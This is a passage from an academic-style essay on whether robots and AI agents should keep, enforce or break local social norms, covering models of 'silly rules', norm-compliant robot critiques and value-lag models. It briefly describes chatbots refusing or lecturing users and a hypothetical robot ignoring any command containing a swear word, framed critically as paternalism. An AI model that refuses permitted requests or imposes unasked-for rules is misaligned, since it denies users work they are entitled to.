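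Valentini's defenders could accept a very weak obligation toward the neighbor, since she thinks guests should take off their shoes for a host who cares about clean floors. Or they could deny that one person may set rules for a public street, but then they would have to explain why a large group may. Neither answer is fully convincing. The burden of compliance, however, seems a smaller problem for machines than for people, because a robot has no pacifist convictions to violate. Its compliance takes the deployer's time and money and may inconvenience users, but a company can estimate these burdens fairly well. The barbecue case supports giving respect some weight as an additional reason, but resting a burdensome requirement on respect alone would be risky.

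The obligation seems to fall on the deployer rather than the agent, because respecting a commitment involves recognizing that it matters to somebody, and it is doubtful that current AI systems do this in the relevant sense. A dog that wanders into a temple shows no disrespect, but its owner does if they know dogs aren't allowed and let it in. The deployer of the cleaning robot is in the owner's position. If an AI agent could have obligations of its own, Valentini's principle would apply to it directly, because the principle covers even those who don't belong to the community or agree with its rules.

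What a norm requires also depends on what exactly people are committed to. Valentini points out that her Catholic friends are committed to attending services themselves, not to her attending them, so respect for them doesn't oblige her to go to church. Likewise, if worshippers are committed only to *people* removing their shoes, a robot on clean wheels doesn't break their norm. The norm also determines who is wronged when it is broken. On Valentini's view, someone who jumps a queue wrongs the people waiting in it, and need not apologize to every passer-by who believes in queuing. If a delivery robot jumps a queue, its deployer likewise owes an apology to the people waiting in it.

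### Fair play and the duties of a guest

Queues work because people hold back when they could push ahead. Someone who enjoys the resulting order without holding back takes advantage of the others. The argument from fair play extends this to machines:

1. Whoever benefits from a practice that others sustain through their restraint should accept a fair share of that restraint.
2. An AI agent that works in a place benefits from such practices there.
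3. So it should accept its share too.

The fair play argument applies to an AI agent's deployer, but not to the agent itself if the agent has no welfare and so cannot benefit. A delivery robot without welfare gains nothing from reaching an elevator sooner. When it pushes in, the company that deployed it and the customer save time, while the people in line lose it. Fair play therefore gives the company a duty, which it can meet by having the robot wait.

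But fair play supports a norm only where widespread breaches would spoil the practice. Valentini describes her father-in-law stopping at a red light in a German village late at night, with nobody in sight. She notes that driving on would not have been free riding, because roads would stay just as safe if everyone did so in the same circumstances. Similarly, a robot that ignores queue markings on the floor when nobody is waiting takes advantage of no one.

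A deployer might also object that it never asked for the benefit. A resident who has always lived with the practice could reasonably say this, but it is a poor objection from a company that chose to send robots there to make money. The company is more like a guest, and guests should normally follow the house rules, even those that don't benefit them. A robot enters a home, an office or a temple by permission, so its deployer should respect the rules there or keep it out.

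But many places have no host. A local bakery's delivery robot has as good a claim to the sidewalk as the baker does, and nobody can set house rules for either of them. With a chatbot, the user is the host. A Japanese user in Berlin who opens a chatbot on her own phone may prefer Japanese manners, and the duties of a guest would support following her preference over local customs. So this argument applies best where an identifiable person or group can admit the machine or turn it away.

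### Dress, speech and conduct

Norms of conduct, such as queuing, have the broadest support. A robot that cuts into a busy line surprises people, makes them wait longer, breaks a rule they care about and benefits from their patience.

The reasons for following norms of speech vary. Germans use the formal "Sie" with adult strangers and "du" with people they know. A chatbot that addresses a stranger as "du" is easy to understand and takes nothing from anyone, so the reasons to avoid it are that it may offend the stranger and seem disrespectful. In a philosophy seminar, participants raise a hand and wait for the chair to call on them. An AI assistant that interrupts whenever it has something to add may also seem offensive and disrespectful, but it also makes the discussion less predictable and unfairly uses up time that others have been waiting for.

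Dress norms have the fewest reasons behind them. A church may require modest clothes, but the rule hardly helps anyone predict what visitors will do, and a visitor in shorts doesn't take unfair advantage of those who covered up. The same is true for a humanlike robot, if the rule covers robots at all.

| Argument | Dress | Speech | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Rarely, except for uniforms that show a role | Turn-taking and familiar scripts | Queuing, keeping to one side, giving way |
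| Offense and harm | Where people find the robot's appearance insulting or disturbing | Forms of address, insults, intrusive questions | Blocking, crowding, noise, taking someone's place |
| Respect | Mainly in religious and ceremonial settings | Where people care about the form of words | Where people care about the practice, even if a breach harms nobody |
| Fair play | Hardly ever | Turn-taking | Where general breaches would spoil the practice |
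| Duties of a guest | Where a host sets a dress code | Where a host sets the tone | Where a host sets house rules |

The case for a dress rule for robots depends almost entirely on how local people feel about it, unless keeping apparently pointless rules helps hold a group together, which is a separate argument. The deployer can't learn how people feel by watching what visitors wear, and has to ask them.

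## Why rules with no evident purpose may matter

A deployer who wants to exempt a robot from some local norms will probably start with those that seem to serve no purpose. Nobody loses anything if a robot greets people in the wrong order, and the arguments so far support following such a rule only where people care about it. However, such rules may be useful as a group even if no single one is.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield developed this idea in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018). They call a rule "silly" if it has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. One example is a dress code that makes people cover their heads in public. A bare head may offend onlookers, who may punish it, but it does them no direct harm. A speed limit is an important rule, because other people are safer when a driver follows it. "Silly" refers only to the lack of a direct effect, and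 the people who follow a silly rule may consider it sacred.

Their main example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows, used nine, and shot most of their game with a shotgun. One Awá man uses bright feathers and makes his arrows 2.3 meters long, while the other men's are at most 1.7 meters. The others mock him, and he doesn't socialize with the village. An AI system that learned arrow-making by working out which steps help an arrow fly would presumably leave the feathers unsmoked, and so would also break with the village's customs.

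### A model of silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a group that has no police. Members depend on one another to punish violations, and each has to judge whether the group is still worth belonging to. A round goes like this:

1. Each member decides whether to take part. Anyone who leaves gets a payoff of 0 from then on.
2. Chance pairs up the members who stay and draws a rule for each pair, either important or silly.
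3. Members who are willing to punish violations ("punishers") pay a small cost, c, to signal this, and the other players see the signal.
4. Chance makes one member of the pair the potential victim and the other the bystander.
5. An outsider keeps the rule if the bystander is a punisher, and otherwise breaks it.
6. If the rule is important, the victim gains R when the outsider keeps it and loses R when the outsider breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way.

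Members know the rules, the payoffs and how often each kind of rule comes up. They don't know what share of the group are punishers. Each member therefore keeps two counts, α for punishers and β for everyone else, which start at values that express her initial beliefs and grow by one with each partner she observes. Her estimate of the chance that the next bystander is a punisher is

p = α / (α + β)

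As the victim in an important round, she can expect

p × R − (1 − p) × R = (2p − 1) × R

This is positive only if p is above one-half. So if signaling takes almost no effort, the group is worth belonging to as long as most members are punishers. A member may stay a little longer when her estimate of p falls just below one-half, because another round gives her more information. Once she leaves, she learns nothing new, so she never has a reason to return.

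The density of silly rules, d, is the share of rounds in which the rule is silly. These rounds come on top of the important ones and don't replace them. At d = 0.9, a member goes through ten rounds in the time that a group without silly rules needs for one, and on average one of the ten is important. To keep the important rounds equally valuable at every density, the researchers adjust the discount factor γ, by which a member marks down a payoff for each round she has to wait:

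γ_d = 1 − (1 − d) × (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.9, the adjusted factor is 0.99. Ten rounds at 0.99 reduce a later payoff about as much as one round at 0.9.

The following numbers are an illustration, not a result from the paper. Suppose a member starts with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, and at each violation she sees whether the bystander punishes it. (In the model, she learns this from the signal, before anyone breaks a rule.) After two important rounds, she has seen two cases in a group without silly rules, but about 20 in a group with d = 0.9. Suppose bystanders punish one of the two cases in the first group and 12 of the 20 in the second.

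| Violations observed | α : β | Estimate p | Standard deviation | Estimate if the next bystander doesn't punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 : 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.2 : 1.8 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 13.2 : 8.8 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

The standard deviation indicates how far off her estimate is likely to be. After two cases, one indifferent bystander is enough to push the estimate below one-half, and she may give up on a group worth staying in. After 20 cases, one indifferent bystander hardly changes the estimate.

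If signaling is free, a higher density d is better for members. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that as d approaches 1, a member loses almost nothing by not knowing the true share of punishers in advance. In their proof, a member stays for 1/√(1 − d) rounds and then decides permanently whether to remain. As d rises, she learns more before deciding and risks less, because she sees more rounds but fewer important ones. At d = 0.99 she stays for 10 rounds, of which an average of 0.1 are important. At d = 0.9999 she stays for 100 rounds, of which an average of 0.01 are important.

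Signaling usually lowers a punisher's payoff, however, so the researchers also simulated groups of 100 members, with R = 1 and 1,000 groups for each setting. When 60 percent of members were punishers and everyone was already fairly sure of this, silly rules only did harm. At c = 0.02, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed, while groups with few kept their size. A member is the victim half the time, so an important round is worth 0.1 to her on average. But at d = 0.9, a punisher signals ten times per important round and loses 0.2 in total.

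Silly rules did help when members were unsure of one another and signals took little effort. The researchers kept the share of punishers at 60 percent but weakened members' initial beliefs to the 1.2 and 0.8 used in the illustration. About three-quarters of the groups with many silly rules (d = 0.9) survived 250 important rounds per member, with an average of 50 people. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilized. In another set of runs, only 40 percent were punishers, so members were better off leaving. Groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which benefited their members.

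This result is about information, and it depends on the assumption that whoever enforces silly rules also enforces important ones, so that seeing a silly rule enforced is evidence that important ones will be too. The model also leaves out the burden on the people who must comply, which matters a great deal in practice. For simplicity, it treats them as outsiders whose payoffs don't count, so a woman who hates covering her head would appear only as a potential rule-breaker.

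### Learners with a harmless taboo

Members of these groups already know how to punish, but real people have to learn how to do it and when it is acceptable. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) points out that metanorms, the informal rules about how to enforce norms, vary substantially across societies.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied this kind of learning in a simulation. Each population had 12 agents, eight of which played at a time. Each agent was a separate neural network that started from random behavior and learned by trial and error to earn more points. The agents ate berries of 24 colors, worth four points each, in a small two-dimensional world. One color was poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent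 ate a poisonous berry, further berries became worth only one point to it. By then it had usually eaten many others, so it was hard to tell which berry had caused the drop.

Agents could also "zap" each other, which cost the attacker 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three conditions:

- With no rules, zapping never paid.
- With an important rule, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed color in the eyes of the others but not in its own. Whoever zapped a marked agent made a net gain of 15 points.
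- With a silly rule added, a harmless berry triggered the same mark as the poisonous one.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With the important rule, they learned to avoid it because punishment followed much sooner than the poison's effect. Adding the silly rule made them learn faster and better. At first they ate more forbidden berries, since there were twice as many, and punished each other more. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than the agents with only one taboo. The researchers also placed individual agents in an empty room with a single object. Agents that had grown up with the silly rule were quicker to punish a marked agent and more likely to avoid the poisonous berry.

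Köster and colleagues explain this by a difference between learning to enforce rules and learning to obey them. Chasing and zapping an offender works the same way whatever the offense, so practice with one rule helps agents enforce all of them, but they have to learn compliance rule by rule. The silly rule gave agents extra practice in punishing, and reliable punishment then made the important rule easier to learn. Populations that punished more early on did spend less time poisoned later. The correlation was strong with one taboo (−0.79 across 15 populations), but with two it was weaker (−0.39) and could be due to chance.

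The advantage didn't last. The researchers divided training into ten periods, and groups with the silly rule earned significantly more only in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The difference in the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons. An earlier draft, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), called the costs of such rules a strong counterweight to their usefulness in the real world. A community of adults who already know how to enforce norms may therefore gain little from another taboo, though its children might still benefit from the practice.

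The researchers also decided which berries were taboo and gave agents large rewards for punishing. They concede that they have not shown that punishment would arise by itself, or that human societies have silly rules for this reason. Silly rules may instead be signals of group membership that take little effort, for instance, or may survive because children copy everything adults do, including the useless parts. The artificial learners also stand in for people, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a robot ignores a custom in a human town.

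### What someone like me would do

Both models assume that members pursue payoffs. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, try to explain norms without payoffs in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). A second paper from largely the same team, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), concentrates on the human side of the theory. People, they propose, mostly act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. It is as if a person answered three questions:

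- What kind of situation is this?
- What kind of person am I?
- What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?

Leibo and colleagues don't mean that people literally talk to themselves this way. They accept that people sometimes list their options and choose the best one, but they regard this as another learned pattern, which people follow where it is customary.

In one example, Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana on a table. She will probably eat the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably take the banana. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden would also steer her toward the banana, perhaps more strongly, and she would remember the rule in many other situations with apples. The rule can affect her choice even if she doesn't know why apples are forbidden and expects no penalty.

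The theory can therefore explain silly rules. On this view, most norms are arbitrary in the way that words are. People could have settled on different ones, but one person can't change them alone. Arbitrary norms can still be serious. Leibo and colleagues point out that which word became a slur is a historical accident, and that this doesn't make using the word any less grave. A chatbot that used a slur because its sounds are harmless would badly misunderstand the rule against it.

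Sanctions also play a different part here than in the berry simulation. They matter mainly as information for everyone who sees or hears of them. When someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the friend learns something about how prime ministers ought to behave, even though the prime minister will never hear of it and so isn't punished.

If this is right, a rule can survive on precedent alone, so its existence is no evidence that it helps anyone. Leibo and colleagues accept that some norms have no material consequences and that others do harm. They consider their theory simpler than those based on rewards, because nobody has to specify what people want. But the theory is also quite flexible, since almost anything a person does can be described afterwards as what "a person such as I" does. It also starts with adults who already have a culture, so it explains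 less about where norms come from. The two simulations are cruder, but they make predictions that evidence could disprove.

### What exempt machines might change

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether many artificial agents that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars on a highway, would affect a human group the same way as removing some of its silly rules, but they leave the question to future research. Neither simulation places such agents among people, so any answer is conjecture, although the models help to show what the answer depends on.

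In the model, group members learn whether people still care about a rule by watching how bystanders react when someone breaks it. In an office where everyone greets each colleague in the morning, for example, a delivery robot might roll in silently. If someone grumbles at the robot or complains to its deployer, the others can see that people still care about the rule. If nobody reacts, they might conclude either that the rule is weakening or that it doesn't cover robots. A robot that greets everyone isn't very informative either. It follows its program whoever is watching, so its greetings are no evidence that people would object if it stayed silent. The model therefore gives little direct support for making machines comply with silly rules, and is more relevant to whether machines should help enforce them.

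Machine bystanders could do damage if people counted them as group members. Suppose a group has 100 people, 60 of them punishers, and adds 25 machines that never react when someone breaks a silly rule. An observer who counts them all will estimate the share of punishers at 60 out of 125, or 48 percent, which is just below the point where membership is worthwhile. If the machines ignore important violations as well, she is right to worry. But if they respond to important ones, for example by reporting thefts, then 85 of the 125 bystanders, or 68 percent, would protect her when it matters, and she might leave a group that has become safer. Silly rules were informative because enforcing them was linked to enforcing important ones, and machines that enforce only the important rules break that link.

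The effect would be much milder if people left machines out of their count. They would lose only the observations that human bystanders would otherwise have provided. In the earlier illustration, cutting the cases from 20 to 10 (with six punished) raises the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.14. The estimate becomes somewhat less precise but isn't biased.

People may discount a machine's norm violations if they can see that it differs from them. An ambulance that runs a red light doesn't lead other drivers to think that red lights no longer matter, because they can see that it's an ambulance and understand why it may do so. The theory of appropriateness suggests the same about obvious machines. If people ask what a person like them would do, a wheeled robot's conduct should have little bearing on the answer. But people also think in terms of roles, such as driver, customer or meeting participant,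 and a machine may share a role with them. The earlier studies of robots in moral dilemmas also suggest that people don't automatically treat a machine as outside their norms. And people can't discount a machine that they don't recognize as one. If a software agent writes emails without the customary greeting, recipients who take it for a person may well conclude that greetings are going out of fashion.

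The number of exempt machines probably matters too. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about 25 percent. That figure may not apply to machines, since nobody knows whether 25 robots in a crowd of 100 would have as much influence as 25 people. But one exempt robot in an airport is unlikely to change what people do, while a city where machines make most of the deliveries may have few human couriers left to set an example.

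Having machines enforce silly rules would be a drastic remedy. Leibo and colleagues observe that chatbots already express disapproval by refusing requests or lecturing users, and they expect that machines could change human culture in ways that would not otherwise happen. They imagine a government ordering every chatbot to reprimand impolite users, which they call "relatively dystopian" for a liberal democracy. Machine enforcement might also fail. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wonder whether silly rules would lose their value as signals once robots learned and enforced them, since a machine's reproach may show only how somebody configured it rather than what a person's colleagues care about.

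A better reason for caution about exemptions is that people often can't tell which rules are silly. Köster and colleagues mention soaking maize in an alkaline solution before eating it. Many cultures that depend on maize do this without knowing why, and people who skip it suffer long-term damage to their health. A designer who asked the cooks what the soaking was for might get no useful answer, and might then let a kitchen robot leave it out to save time. Asking what a norm protects is a good procedure, but if nobody knows, the designer has less reason to drop the norm than if someone had checked and found that it protects nothing.

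If a rule really is silly, whether an agent follows it should depend mostly on how much time and effort that takes. A robot can greet people in the right order with almost no effort, so even a slight chance that the custom matters is reason enough to do it. When an agent can't keep every rule, it should drop the silly ones first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system that treats all the rules it sees enforced as equally important will cut back on all of them equally. A hospital robot carrying urgent medication should skip the greetings but still give way to a patient on crutches.

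## Objections to machines that follow norms

People keep harmful norms as readily as useful ones. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The Seven Troubles with Norm-Compliant Robots*, object that robotics researchers tend to treat norms as a record of good behavior and assume that a robot that learns local norms will automatically benefit the people around it. But most white Americans once kept the norms of racial segregation, and norms about femininity helped to deny women the vote. An agent that follows a norm does what people expect of it, which may or may not be right. Coggins and Steinert describe seven ways norm-following robots can go wrong, though they don't want researchers to give up on them.

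Many examples in these objections involve a robot that does more than follow a norm. A machine *keeps* a norm if its own behavior complies, as when a robot speaks quietly in a library. It *enforces* a norm if it tries to make other people comply, for example by shushing them, reminding them of the norm, refusing to serve them or reporting them. The reasons for keeping norms don't automatically justify enforcing them.

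Some machines already enforce rules. In September 2021, HTX, a Singapore government technology agency, began a three-week trial of a patrol robot called Xavier (unrelated to the one that stood in line for coffee) in a busy part of the city. HTX's *Meet our newest patrol pal Xavier* (2021) lists the "undesirable social behaviours" the robot would detect, including smoking in prohibited areas, illegal hawking and gatherings of more than five people. The robot alerts a control center and displays a message to the public. In Hangzhou, China, 15 humanoid robots started traffic duty in May 2026. Human officers still do the enforcing, according to Popa's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026). But AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) reports that a robot there politely warns e-bike riders without helmets, and a public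 warning is already a mild sanction.

These robots mostly look for people breaking the law, but similar ones could look for people breaking customs. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022), which examines how strongly a robot should object to bad behavior, warns that this could turn into "norm policing" and give oppressive governments another tool for surveillance.

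### Whose norms the machine follows

Coggins and Steinert call their first trouble norm bias. People often don't notice that a norm is local until they break somebody else's. Dutch friends of different genders may greet each other with three kisses on the cheeks, for example, and a British visitor who holds out a hand instead can embarrass everyone. Designers have the same blind spots. Suppose a western European company asks people in the service industry how a receptionist robot should behave. They may mention that visitors are supposed to uncover their faces at work, so the robot politely asks everyone to take off sunglasses and scarves. A Muslim woman may then feel that the robot and its owners have disrespected her. (Coggins and Steinert write of women who wear a hijab, but a hijab leaves the face visible, so the example fits a face veil better.)

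One proposed remedy is to involve marginalized groups in the design. This would probably catch the problem of a robot asking a visitor to remove her veil, although no panel can include everyone the robot might meet. A simpler solution is for the robot to greet visitors and find their appointments without enforcing a rule about clothes, and to leave any identity check to a person who can listen to objections. Some bias would remain, because even a robot that follows norms without enforcing them has to choose between greetings, such as a handshake or three kisses. But the wrong greeting causes only a moment of awkwardness, which is less serious than a rule that may force a visitor to choose between her religion and her appointment.

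The second problem is paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Experts choose the norms they consider beneficial, and the robot imposes them on users who never agreed to them. Coggins and Steinert imagine a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word. They argue that swearing, except for slurs and hate speech, harms nobody, so users should be free to do it. A medical robot that orders patients to lose weight without consulting them would be a more serious case.

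This objection applies only to enforcement, since a robot that never swears doesn't restrict anyone else's vocabulary. It also doesn't apply to all enforcement, because some norms protect third parties. When a library robot asks a loud visitor to lower his voice, the request is for the readers' benefit, not his. A user who can easily switch off a language filter also has little reason to object.

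Letting users choose the norms would avoid paternalism, but it leads to a third problem, the tyranny of the majority. If 51 percent of users vote for a norm and 49 percent vote against it, nearly half of them get a robot they think behaves badly. Requiring a larger majority could entrench what John Stuart Mill called "dead dogma", meaning popular ideas that nobody examines anymore. Handshakes, for example, spread germs and force people who dislike physical contact to touch strangers, but they would probably still win a vote in most English-speaking countries. In a community of bigots, an overwhelming majority might choose bigoted norms.

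A hypernorm can rule out bigoted norms because it limits what any vote can decide. Narrow votes are harder to deal with, but a robot doesn't have to treat everyone the same way. It can shake hands with people who offer a hand and nod to everyone else. A vote is needed only when everyone has to share one behavior, such as the volume of announcements, and then somebody will be unhappy whatever the robot does. How much the minority suffers depends mainly on enforcement. People who dislike handshakes can live with a robot that shakes hands with others, but they would reasonably resent one that scolded them for not shaking hands.

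### Norms that people keep but don't want

The other problems can arise even if a machine only follows norms. One is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it because each wrongly believes the others support it. Coggins and Steinert cite research on American college students who drank heavily to fit in, although many of their classmates also disliked heavy drinking. In the 1970s, the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans overestimated how many other white people supported strict racial segregation, which was by then a minority position.

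When people publicly support a norm they privately dislike, developers who ask them about it or watch them follow it will record their support as real. A robot built to follow that norm then makes it look even more popular, which makes the people who dislike it feel more alone.

In a hypothetical office of 20 people, everyone uses titles for managers in the group chat, writing "Dr. Weber" instead of "Anna". Four people like this and 16 would prefer first names. The developer of an AI assistant for the chat runs a survey that isn't anonymous. The four supporters say they favor titles, and so do 12 of the opponents, because they fear seeming rude. The developer therefore records 80 percent support for a norm that 20 percent want.

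Suppose also that the opponents differ in how many others must use first names before they will. One switches unprompted. The second switches once at least 5 percent of the chat's participants use first names, the third at 10 percent, and so on in steps of five points, up to the last at 75 percent.

| | 20 people | 20 people and one assistant that uses titles |
|---|---|---|
| Share using first names after one person switches | 1 of 20, or 5% | 1 of 21, or 4.8% |
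| Does the second person follow? | Yes | No |
| People using first names in the end | 16 | 1 |

The assistant has only kept the norm, without enforcing it, and the others have counted it as one more participant who is happy with titles. The example is deliberately fragile, since each step only just succeeds. If the steps were three points instead of five, it would take 14 assistants to stop the change. If people ignored the assistant's manners because it is a machine, it would have no effect.

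Coggins and Steinert suggest using focus groups to find out whether people endorse a norm or follow it because they think their peers expect them to. An anonymous survey would probably work better, because people in a focus group still speak in front of others. It should ask what each person wants and what she thinks the others want. In the office, answers to the first question would show 20 percent support, and answers to the second would presumably put it much higher. Publishing both results might be enough to end the norm. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) cites studies in which people quickly changed their behavior once they learned what others privately thought.

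Asking simulated people instead would be risky. YS put AI agents into groups of 20 to discuss a policy, after assigning 16 of them to oppose it privately and four to support it. Across 100 scenarios, between 64 and 94 percent of the private opponents didn't voice their opposition in the group, depending on the language model. When YS removed the instructions to fit in and the suggestion that most others supported the policy, the figures were still between 52 and 92 percent.

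YS then had one participant openly criticize the policy and ask whether anyone agreed. Opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48 percent of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in at most 26 percent with each of the other seven models, and in none with one of them. The agents were playing assigned roles, so this is weak evidence about real offices. But a developer who relied on such a simulation to learn what people in an office want would probably hear too little dissent.

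People sometimes openly agree that a norm should go but keep following it out of habit, because finding a better one takes effort. Coggins and Steinert call this a path of least resistance. They describe a company whose staff believe in treating men and women equally but still listen less carefully to women in charge. If these staff design robots, they may give a masculine voice to a robot that issues commands and a feminine voice to one that helps people.

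Designing robots to fit gender stereotypes can have short-term benefits. *Gender and Robots* (2022), a literature review, cites one study in which participants preferred a healthcare robot that presented as female, and another in which matching a robot's voice to the stereotype for its task made communication more effective. The review still urges roboticists to give up these benefits. Coggins and Steinert point out that doing so could also lead staff to resent a robot that departs from their habits or tells them to reflect on their behavior.

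The staff have already said they value equality, which gives the deployer a fairly good reason to depart from their habits. The deployer can do this without lecturing them, for example by assigning voices to robots at random.

### Norms that change

A robot can also keep following a norm that people have abandoned. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many Europeans gave up handshakes within a few weeks. Office dress codes have relaxed much more slowly, partly through the example of famous executives who came to work in casual clothes. Coggins and Steinert point out that a robot would have trouble keeping up with such changes, because the first person to drop a norm looks the same as someone merely breaking it. If the robot waits, it may help preserve a norm that people want to leave behind, but if it reacts quickly, it may copy an ordinary offender. Its training material can also be out of date.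 A system that learns norms from children's stories, for instance, may learn 20-year-old ideas about parenting.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explains why changes in norms are hard to foresee. People are often more likely to adopt a norm as it becomes more common, and beyond a tipping point it may spread to nearly everyone. The norm it replaces can therefore look secure until shortly before it collapses.

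Coggins and Steinert propose continually retraining robots on current material. This would help with gradual changes in norms. People also have trouble keeping up with these, and others usually forgive them for being slightly old-fashioned. When it is unclear whether a norm has changed, a robot can often choose something acceptable under both the old norm and the new one, such as greeting someone with a nod. If an old norm suddenly becomes dangerous, as shaking hands did during the COVID-19 pandemic, the deployer should change the robot's behavior directly rather than wait for it to learn, because a health agency's announcement is much easier to notice than a shift in what people do.

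The last of the seven troubles is that machines change norms. A robot nurse may have a perfect bedside manner but be unable to give medicine or handle an emergency. Patients then have to remember what not to ask it, and human nurses have to remember not to leave patients alone with it for too long. These become new norms in the hospital, and neither group may like them. People may also come to see it as normal to leave care to machines that feel nothing. Coggins and Steinert also give the example of voice assistants, whose users get used to giving blunt commands. In a 2019 YouGov survey, more than half of users said they were rude to their assistants, although this doesn't show that they were ruder to people.

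A Japanese experiment offers more direct evidence that a machine's good behavior can weaken a norm. *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, by Winkle, Jackson and colleagues, reports that people in this experiment were less inclined to litter after watching a human pick up litter. Watching a robot do the same made them feel less guilty about littering, perhaps because cleaning up now seemed to be the robot's job.

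This is more an objection to using machines than to having them follow norms. A rude robot nurse would change the hospital at least as much as a polite one. The new norms could also be better than the old ones, though Coggins and Steinert mostly describe losses. Attempts to prevent the change can be paternalistic. A voice assistant that answered only when users said "please" might protect ordinary politeness, but it would have the same problem as the robot that ignores swearing.

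### One model in millions of settings

A receptionist robot with outdated manners affects one lobby, but a single language model can talk to people in millions of places at once. If it keeps a norm that people would otherwise have let lapse, it could freeze that norm everywhere. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, make a similar argument about machines that give moral advice or make moral decisions:

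1. People prefer machines whose moral judgments match their own, so companies build in the values that are common today.
2. People come to rely on these machines, much as some Jews, even non-religious ones, ask a rabbi to make a difficult medical decision for them.
3. The more they rely on machines, the less they are influenced by other people who want to change the prevailing values.
4. Moral progress has depended on minorities winning over the majority, through argument, example and self-sacrifice.
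5. So such machines are likely to hold back moral progress.

Kenward and Sinclair compare this to "frozen accidents" in English employment law, where rules made for masters and servants survive because later rules build on them. The same could happen to social norms. People normally abandon a norm at different times, and those who go first show the others that it can be done. An example is the first person to call a colleague by her first name in the office chat. Identical copies of a model might all keep the norm until their developer changes them.

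Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study a related effect with a mathematical model. Each person has an AI assistant, and three things happen at every step:

- The person's values move toward those that best fit current circumstances, at a rate w.
- The assistant updates its picture of the person's values, at a rate λ.
- The assistant pulls the person back toward that picture, with a strength α.

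If circumstances change at a constant speed v, and people don't influence each other, the person's values end up trailing behind by a constant distance:

lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

With the default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40v, so the person is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull (α = 0), she would be only 20 steps behind. The lag shrinks when the assistant learns faster, from 220 steps at λ = 0.01 to 24 at λ = 0.5. The person may not notice the lag, because her assistant still seems to understand her well when both are out of date.

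In another version of the model, institutions also adapt to what people value, so that slow people make for slow institutions. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". With κ as the rate at which institutions respond, and v₀ as the speed at which circumstances would change on their own, the actual speed is

v = v₀ / (1 + (κ / w) × (1 + α / λ))

If institutions respond as fast as people learn (κ = w) and the other settings stay the same, society moves at half of v₀ without the assistants' pull and at a third of v₀ with it.

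These figures come from a model, not from observations of real people. The model also assumes that some set of values is best at any given time, so holding people back from it always counts as a loss. Someone who thinks a particular change is for the worse might welcome the delay. Each assistant here follows its own user, unlike a single AI model that treats everyone alike. Tomašev and colleagues cover that second case in an extension, where values set by the developer pull everyone toward a "normative monoculture", even if people have little influence on one another.

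However, a central model can also change much faster than a human population, since a developer could make it drop a norm everywhere overnight. The danger is then that a company decides when millions of conversations should change, rather than that the norm freezes. Tomašev and colleagues concede that faster learning by each assistant might make the assistants' behavior oscillate.

The argument from scale is therefore a good reason to vary a model's social behavior by setting and to review it regularly. It is a weaker reason to exempt the model from local norms altogether, because a model that followed none would presumably behave the same way everywhere, which is also a kind of monoculture.

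### Machines that break norms on purpose

Developers could instead give machines better norms than people currently have. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that robot designers might start with the goal of breaking gender norms. Kenward and Sinclair doubt that progressive machines would solve their problem, for two reasons. First, an engineer who tries to reflect prevailing norms can claim a sort of democratic legitimacy, but one who picks progressive values is mostly expressing a personal outlook. Second, people tend to resent do-gooders and discount the opinions of outsiders, and a moralizing machine would be both. However, Kenward and Sinclair know of no research that has directly tested whether people react this way to machines.

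*Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms* (Winkle, Melsión and colleagues, 2021) studied how a female-presenting robot should respond to sexist abuse. Digital assistants usually refuse to engage, which may suggest that women put up with such treatment. When the robot answered back, girls found it more credible, and the researchers also report less gender bias among boys.

The later study by Winkle and colleagues repeated the experiment with 225 adults at universities in the United States, Sweden and Japan. Participants watched a video in which the robot encourages two young people to study robotics and the young man responds with a sexist insult. The robot then either refuses to respond, explains that gender-balanced teams make better robots, or insults him back. Participants found the robot more credible when it gave a reason than when it refused to respond. The evidence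 about insulting him back was inconclusive, and none of the responses meaningfully changed participants' gender bias.

To enforce the norm that people shouldn't abuse each other, the robot in these studies breaks the norm that a female-sounding assistant should stay meek. The participants didn't show the backlash that Kenward and Sinclair predict, but they were onlookers, and the person being corrected is probably the most likely to feel resentment. The robot's credibility also doesn't show that it changed norms, and the adult study found no evidence that it did.

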